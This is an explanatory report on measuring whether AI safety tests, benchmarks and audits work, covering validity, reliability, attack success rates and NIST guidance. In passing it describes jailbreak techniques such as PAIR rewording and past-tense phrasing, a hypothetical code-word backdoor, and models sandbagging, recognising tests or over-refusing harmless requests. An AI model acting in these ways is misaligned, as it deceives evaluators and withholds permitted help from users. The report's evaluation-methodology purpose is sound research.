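# Measuring whether AI safety testing and auditing works, and the proposal to fund NIST to study it

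## What AI safety tests and audits are, and what it means for them to work

AI safety testing is the practice of putting an AI model through set tasks or situations and recording what it does, to judge what harm it could cause. Practitioners call each procedure an evaluation or a test. An audit is an examination of a model or its developer's safety practices, usually by outsiders, that ends in a judgement others can rely on. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, governments use them to track what new models can do, and some laws now require audits. The methods have had far less scrutiny than the models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that tests vary greatly in quality and that evidence on how well risk management works in practice remains limited.

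Most of this work concerns frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose results across a wide range of capability tests are at most a year behind the best. The set of frontier models therefore changes as the field advances, and it always includes the systems that people have had the least time to study. Because one general-purpose model may write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, testers cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it.

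### The main kinds of check

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. Some of the best-known examples come from the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and standards, calibrates instruments and accredits laboratories. Its AI center, which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests frontier models and writes voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. (The wording follows an executive order of September 2026 which, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains, tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".)

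By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal does not reveal whether the model could have answered. Related capability tests measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to such tests, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

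Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. A model may be able to write a fraudulent email but almost never write one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) studied one propensity, the tendency to refuse, by putting 141 protein-design requests to 19 models. The requests came in sets of three that kept the task constant and changed only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues took this as a sign that the refusals came more from the service through which users reach the model than from the model itself.

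That possibility is one reason to test safeguards separately. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring its users. A safeguard test measures whether that protection still works when someone tries to get around it. One experiment in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used PAIR, an automated attack in which a second AI model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target model answers. PAIR drew harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 56% of cases.

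In red-teaming, a group of people, sometimes with automated help, plays the part of an attacker and adapts to whatever the system does instead of following a fixed script. Bengio and colleagues cite a simple discovery of this sort, that putting a harmful request into the past tense, so that it reads like a question about history, can get around a model's safety training. The freedom to adapt makes red-teaming useful, but it also makes results hard to compare, because they can change with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

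Audits of a developer's practices cover more than the model. A thief could copy a model from a badly secured server, or a company could cause harm with a system it uses only internally, and testing the public product would not reveal either danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine information security, internal use and how a company makes safety decisions. Part of that work is verification, which means confirming a specific claim. If a company states that only a handful of employees can copy its most advanced model, an auditor might check this by reading the access logs and interviewing staff.

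### From a test result to a release decision

A test score has no effect until someone acts on it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in risk management. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, compares that estimate with its limit, and reduces the risk until it falls within the limit.

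Frontier developers have turned this sequence into "if-then" commitments, which tie a test result to an action. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2025 policy, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, had two such thresholds. At "High" the company required safeguards and security controls, and at "Critical" it would halt further development until its protections met a stricter standard. Under such commitments, test results determine whether a developer can release a model on ordinary terms, must restrict it or must withhold it.

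In practice, test results are often less definite than the policy. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they released it with stronger safeguards. If the tests had underestimated the risk, the developers would have released the same models with weaker protection. Overestimating the risk can also keep a useful model from people who would have done no harm with it. Bengio and colleagues add that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so much depends on the quality of the tests.

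### Six questions about one refusal test

"Does the test work?" contains at least five separate questions, and an audit raises one more.

| Question | Terms | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the intended property? | Construct validity | Check whether the items reflect one property, and whether the score rises and falls with it |
| Would another tester get the same result? | Reliability | Repeat the test, with the same tester and with others |
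| Does the test find flaws that are present? | Detection rate, false alarm rate | Run the test on models with known flaws and on sound models |
| Does the model show its real abilities and behaviour? | Elicitation, sandbagging, evaluation awareness | Try harder to bring out the ability, and look for signs that the model recognises the test |
| Do results predict what happens in use? | Predictive validity | Compare results with behaviour and incidents after release |
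| Can readers trust the auditor? | Independence, access, competence | Ask who paid, what the auditor could see, and who checks the auditor's work |

In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a model 500 harmful questions and it refuses to answer 480, a score of 96%. The developer has set the pass mark at 95%, so the model passes.

**Does the test measure the intended property?** The score describes 500 answers, and treating it as a measure of safety requires a further inference. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined that inference for HarmBench, a published set of about 400 harmful requests, using results from 81 models. They reasoned that if a single tendency to refuse lay behind the scores, a statistical model with one scale should predict which requests each AI model would refuse about as well as a statistical model with several. The best one-scale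 version had a prediction error of 0.322 on held-out results, compared with 0.258 for a version with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two AI models with the same total score could therefore behave quite differently. One might recite copyrighted song lyrics, while the other might explain a cyberattack. Stewart and colleagues limit the finding to this group of models.

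The invented test has a cruder defect as well, because it contains only harmful questions. A model that refused everything, cake recipes included, would score 100%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a real case of the ambiguity. A small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 99% of harmful requests written in code, which fitted equally well with a model that recognised the harm and one that refused anything in code. Only harmless requests in the same code could tell the two explanations apart. With both kinds of request, a tester can calculate a statistic called Youden's J:

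J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. When Weidener and colleagues ranked the models they tested by J, xAI's Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, but it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

**Would another tester get the same result?** A tester who repeats the refusal test with the same questions and settings will probably count close to 480 refusals again. But another tester might write a different system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's question, and that can change the result. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their requests with five models. The refusal rates of the Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other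 models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

Scoring is another source of disagreement, because a person or program has to decide which answers count as refusals. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, one automated judge wrongly marked between 61% and 70% of the answers to harmless requests as successful attacks, so it was in effect detecting whether the model answered at all.

**Does the test find flaws that are present?** Suppose someone has trained the model to answer any question containing a certain code word. None of the test's 500 questions contains the word, so the flawed model scores 96%, the same as a sound one would. A researcher can measure how well the test detects flaws by building models with known flaws and testing them alongside sound ones. If the test flags three of ten flawed models, its detection rate is 30%. If it also flags two of ten sound models, its false alarm rate is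 20%.

Both errors also occur with single answers. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 frontier models sometimes hedged and then helped anyway with requests in the riskiest group, which a simple count of refusals cannot detect. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46.0% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to just 2.7%, so treating every non-refusal as dangerous would have flagged more than half of its answers.

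**Does the model show its real abilities and behaviour?** Refusing is a propensity, something a model tends to do, so 480 refusals are weak evidence of what it can do. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built around US criminal law, covers Gemma-2B, an older and very small Google model that refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the time depending on the attack method. When an attack succeeded, the model could produce structured, step-by-step answers about as specific as those of larger models. Finding out what a refusing model can do requires elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to draw out its best performance.

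The score could mislead even as a measure of propensity, because five hundred blunt requests for help with crimes look very much like a test. A model that recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might behave better than usual, and in a capability test it might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

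**Do results predict what happens in use?** Real users spread a request over several messages, switch languages, or reach the model through another company's product. Putting a model inside another product can change the results a great deal. When researchers put GPT-6-Luna inside DrugAgent, a system for drug research, its explicit refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. Its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%, so the drop in refusals was a poor guide to the change in harm. With GPT-5.2 and a chemistry system called CACTUS, refusals under the PAIR attack rose from 10% to 40%. The bare model's refusal rate doesn't predict either outcome. This is one small example of what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap between test performance and the real world.

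**Can readers trust the auditor?** The developer may have run the test itself, picked the 500 questions and published the best of several attempts. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this. Brundage and colleagues report that, under current arrangements, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. A smaller version of the problem arises when an AI judge grades a model from its own company, which Weidener and colleagues made sure did not happen in their study. HELM Safety, the leaderboard from which Stewart and colleagues took their HarmBench scores, uses two AI judges. One is an OpenAI model, and the models scored include 21 from OpenAI. This overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but a careful reader would want to know about it.

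Even an honest auditor could get the same 96% every time from a test that measures the wrong thing. Well-chosen questions are also of little use if nobody outside the company can check how it scored the answers.

### Passing a test and being safe

"The model passed" means that the model met the pass mark on a particular test. This is true of the model with 480 refusals, even if the questions were badly chosen.

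The better a safety test is, the stronger the evidence it provides when it finds no danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because none were identified, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A test can also find no danger because it is faulty. If the software fails to deliver an attack properly, the attack will fail even if the system is vulnerable to it.

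The detection rate affects how likely a cleared model is to be flawed. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and the test never raises a false alarm. With a detection rate of 30%, the test misses 7 of the 10 flawed models and clears all 90 sound ones, so about 7% of the models it clears are flawed (7 out of 97), a modest improvement on the 10% before testing. With a detection rate of 90%, the figure would be about 1% (1 out of 91). Nobody can tell which case applies without measuring the detection rate.

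"The model is safe" is a much broader claim. It concerns harm in actual use, which depends on who has access to the model, what tools it can operate, whether its safeguards hold and how well the company protects it from theft. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give a similar assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some developers' policies refer instead to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A refusal score could be one piece of evidence in that argument, and how much it counts would depend on the answers to the six questions.

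## Whether a safety test measures safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. It matters when interpreting the hypothetical refusal score of 96%, as it does for any benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

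The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers often study constructs, things that nobody can observe directly. A psychologist has to infer anxiety, for example, from answers to a questionnaire. Bean and colleagues trace formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, citing Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 article "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". Samuel Messick described validation as "scientific inquiry into score meaning" in the subtitle of a 1995 paper. Work on AI benchmarks still cites that paper, including *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026). On this view, researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

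*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this thinking to computer systems that score people. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The program's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the score concerns arrests, and police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. Other researchers have since extended the approach to AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) among these efforts.

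### From a property to a claim

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) divides measurement into four levels: the loose idea people start with, an explicit definition of it, the instrument (in AI testing, the tasks and the scoring rule), and the measurements. Anyone who draws a claim from the measurements still has to justify it.

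A tester who wants to measure whether a model resists helping with fraud needs a definition of "help" that settles whether explaining how phishing works counts, or only writing a message that is ready to send. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from a loose idea to a measurement instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of instructions that ask crowdworkers to label a system's outputs as stereotyping or not. If nobody has defined stereotyping, two workers can both follow the instructions and still disagree.

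The tester must then choose the tasks, and can include only a few hundred of the countless ways people could ask for help with fraud. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show how well a model would handle larger ones. A fraud test made up of blunt one-line requests would have a similar gap, because a real fraudster might just ask for a "customer notice".

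A test's score can depend on abilities unrelated to the property being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured answers, for example in a particular data format. A model can fail such a test because it formats its answer badly.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, which report a score, from normative claims that a model is safe enough. A normative claim about fraud also requires a judgement about how much help with committing fraud is tolerable, which the tester cannot get from the score.

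### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers follow these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out clearly irrelevant articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

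| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% defined the property; 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 12.3% drew items only from datasets that were easy to obtain |
| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a set answer; 17.1% relied at least partly on an AI judge |
| Claim | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity; 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar properties |

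Almost every article that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a weakness in at least one area. Contested definitions matter most for safety. The reviewers found that benchmarks for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) often try to measure properties such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed meaning.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excluded tests that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the private tests used in many release decisions.

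A second review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had already identified. About 79% used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm. Under a pass-or-fail rule, an insult and instructions for making a poison can each count as one failure.

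### Evidence that a test measures the right property

The most direct check is for experts to read a test's items and judge whether they represent the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this content validity. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this for 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had reported that attacks succeeded most often with prompts about political activities, over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts in that category, one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Much of the apparent failure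 may therefore have been models answering acceptable questions.

Researchers can also check a test by comparing it with other tests. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with those of tests of different properties (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a way to examine both in 1959, and Desai and colleagues adapted it to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

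Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Among tests of refusal, bias, or detection of unsafe content, many pairs that shared a label had correlations near or below zero. Among capability benchmarks, rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning tests as within each group, so the two kinds of test may not measure separate abilities.

The method can also expose a single mislabelled test. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together. The model must say who is strong, choosing from "Maria", "John" and the correct answer, "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy matched reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched other bias benchmarks. The average strength of the correlation differed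 by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so readers may be learning about the model's reasoning when they think they are learning about its bias. The same check supported OR-Bench's label as a test of whether models refuse harmless requests.

Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests might agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues looked for this in benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that benchmarks that used an AI judge tended to agree, and that sharing a judge predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did. When they divided the scoring methods more finely, sharing a subject did help predict agreement, but only about half as much as sharing a method did.

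*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises further kinds of evidence in Jacobs and Wallach's scheme. One is whether measurements support what researchers already know about the property being measured. For example, a model's score for resisting harmful requests should fall if someone deliberately removes its safety training. Another is whether scores predict behaviour in use, which requires data from after release.

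Weak agreement between tests does not by itself prove that either one is bad. Two refusal benchmarks may define refusal differently, and each may measure it well by its own definition. A low correlation is a reason to read the test items.

### Eight safety benchmarks and more than one property

Correlations between total scores treat every item alike. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, models each answer separately. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a version with this formula:

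P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on a hidden scale, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose position equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving the safe answer. If a is 1, a model one unit above that point has a 73% chance and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the tester learns much more from a single answer. Researchers estimate all three values from the pattern of answers.

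Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 items. They fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, so each model had up to eight positions, one per benchmark. If the benchmarks all measured one property called safety, a model's positions should be high or low together.

To find out, they ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions can account for a set of correlations. One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They preferred the version with three dimensions, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

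Models that did well on some of the benchmarks tended to do badly on others. Their positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the eight scores would hide this conflict. A developer could also raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, because five of the eight benchmarks reward refusal.

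Some statistical criteria favoured two dimensions and others three, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a firm result. They also caution that their names for the dimensions are summaries and not validated constructs.

The three groups also coincide with three ways of scoring, which is a further reason for caution. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching scores both in the contextual-harm group, and other automatic tools score the two in the truthfulness group. Given what Desai and colleagues found about shared methods, some of the apparent grouping may come from the scoring. Whether the groups reflect real differences in what the benchmarks measure or only differences in scoring, they would undermine the use of a single safety score. Stewart and colleagues' finding that HarmBench alone needs several scales is also evidence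 against a single score.

Researchers can also use item response theory to shorten a test by selecting the most informative items. For three of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. A developer could use such a test to check a model frequently during training. The short test would still measure whatever the full benchmark measures, so it would share any faults the benchmark has.

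### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety score can rise simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. They scored 26 chat models for general capability, using the single dimension that best summarised the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

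Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company that trained a larger model could therefore expect a better alignment score without doing any safety work.

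The correlation between safety and capability scores can show whether a safety test adds information beyond what a capability test would provide. A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could also do more harm in the wrong hands. A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, since a score based on coin tosses would also be unrelated to capability.

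The models in that study are now old, but Desai and colleagues found related patterns in newer ones. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal were exceptions and appeared to measure something distinct. The overall results held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

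More capable models can score worse on safety benchmarks. In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, a model is given a description of a person, including their race and gender, and must predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark penalises differences between groups in these predictions. A model that knows more about real income inequality may produce larger differences and score worse. Desai and colleagues suggest this could explain the benchmark's strong negative correlation with knowledge tests.

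Their comparison did not control for general capability, so it cannot show how much information about safety each score adds beyond capability. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. That would at least let readers see when a safety score is hard to distinguish from a measure of capability.

### Attack success rates that cannot be compared

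Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in drawing out forbidden behaviour. Readers use these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are valid only if the rates describe the same kind of quantity and each rate measures it accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a study that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. But for each harmful request, the new method produced 392 answers and selected the most promising for judging, while the older method produced one final answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

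The number of attempts has a large effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose as they made the model's answers more random. They also put 160 unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and obtained at least one apparent success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 sophisticated attacks in the study that supplied the prompts had scored 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the reported success could come from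 asking again.

The second problem, inaccurate measurement, can arise even when the number of attempts is equal. A judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes, so the expected rate is:

reported rate = (true rate × share of successes recognised) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures miscounted)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models and still make one look considerably safer than the other. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time against both models. If the judge counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures against the first model as successes, the reported success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, the reported rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models.

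These examples involve old models, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary and to any imperfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define success precisely, compare rates calculated in the same way, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists.

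### Whether safety is too contested to measure

Better methods may not help if safety is the wrong kind of thing to measure. People disagree about what counts as harm, and Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness, a related idea, as "essentially contested", meaning that it has several legitimate and sometimes conflicting interpretations. Safety also depends on who is using the model and why. Yu and colleagues point out that the ability to tutor someone in chemistry can also help someone to cause harm. On this view, we should expect the weak agreement between safety benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues accept that it may reflect the nature of safety rather than poor measurement.

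The objection is persuasive against a single safety score for all purposes, but less persuasive against measures of narrower properties. For example, a tester could measure how often a model supplies a working phishing message to a member of the public within ten attempts. That definition includes the context, and someone who thinks it too narrow can say exactly what is missing. Chouldechova and colleagues propose the same approach for attacks, in which the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals matter, and what resources the attacker has. People can then debate the definition separately from whether the test measures the defined property.

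A narrowly defined property is easier to measure but may not be important. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a tester could define unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which would make the measurement exact but useless. Someone also has to decide which narrow properties matter and how to combine them. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. A safety score could legitimately do the same, but its designers would have to defend their choice of parts and the weight of each. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of value, because mathematics can make them harder to follow for the people the system will affect.

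## How precise and repeatable test results are

Even if a tester clearly defines a narrow property and chooses suitable tasks for it, the test can be unreliable, giving a different score the next day. In the hypothetical refusal test, the model scored 96%, but it might have scored differently on another set of 500 requests. It might also have scored differently on a second attempt at the same requests, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The score also depends on who or what grades the answers, on the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits) and on many small choices made by the team running the test.

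Standard statistical formulas account for variation in test results caused by the choice of questions and the model's randomness, but not for variation caused by the grader, the harness or the team running the test, which can matter more.

### The margin of error around a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the ordinary statistics of experiments to AI tests. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions that the tester could have asked. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move from one such sample to the next. For a test that scores each answer as pass or fail, the formula is:

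standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of passes and n is the number of questions. For a score of 96% on 500 questions, the standard error is 0.88 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 94.3% to 97.7%. The model passed the developer's mark of 95%, but that mark lies inside the interval, so the model's refusal rate on requests of this kind in general could still be below 95%. If the score stayed at 96%, the tester would need about 1,500 questions to raise the bottom of the interval above 95%.

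Yu and colleagues found that the safety benchmarks they reviewed typically gave a single figure without a confidence interval.

The formula is correct only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 500 requests cover 50 crimes, each worded in ten ways, and the model always responds the same way to all ten wordings of a crime. The tester then has only 50 independent observations, so the standard error is 2.8 points instead of 0.88, and the margin on either side of the score is 5.4 points instead of 1.7.

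Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's correction adds a term for the questions within each one:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products of their deviations from s̄ are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction nearly disappears.

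Miller tried the correction on Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same math problems in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so a tester cannot guess the size of the correction from the format alone.

### Repeated answers and comparisons between models

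The model's randomness adds to the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A tester can reduce it by asking each question K times and averaging the answers:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

The variance is the square of the standard error. Only the second term shrinks as K grows, so repetition can remove only part of the variance. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, so the tester needs more questions to reduce it further. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so asking 500 questions five times does not give 2,500 independent results.

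Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its choice of words, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, a model may always get right a question that it gets right two times in three at normal temperature, and may never get right one that it usually gets right one time in three. The answers become steadier, but the differences between questions grow and the average score can shift. Temperature zero also does not guarantee identical answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to collect their benchmark answers and still had to allow for online services that did not reproduce their own answers exactly.

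Small differences between models deserve particular suspicion. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Suppose a second model refuses 94% of the same 500 requests. If the tester treats the two results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the two-point difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the models might not differ at all. But both models faced the same questions, and some requests are probably harder to refuse than others for both. Miller therefore compares the models question by question:

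standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the interval narrows to between 0.1 and 3.9 points, which just excludes zero. The tester doesn't need to ask more questions to get this precision, but does need to keep the individual results, because the two published totals are not enough to calculate the narrower interval.

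The same reasoning can show in advance whether a test is worth running. Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. In another of his examples, a test of 198 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or at least 7.5 points with ten.

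### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

Two NIST documents from early 2026 deal with these problems. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) is voluntary guidance for people who run tests. NIST announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

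According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST recommends that testers give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also says the choice to allow internet access during a test matters, because a model may find the answers online.

The second document, AI 800-3, concerns the analysis. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions.

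For the refusal test, the distinction changes the margin of error. If the model always responded the same way to each of the 500 requests, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 96%, with no uncertainty from sampling. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because it might refuse fewer of another 500 requests. A release decision nearly always depends on generalized accuracy, since users will make requests that weren't in the test.

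NIST's *New Report*, released on 19 February 2026, summarises an analysis of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the benchmark. A buyer could therefore know that one model beat another on a benchmark but have too little evidence to expect it to do better on those other questions.

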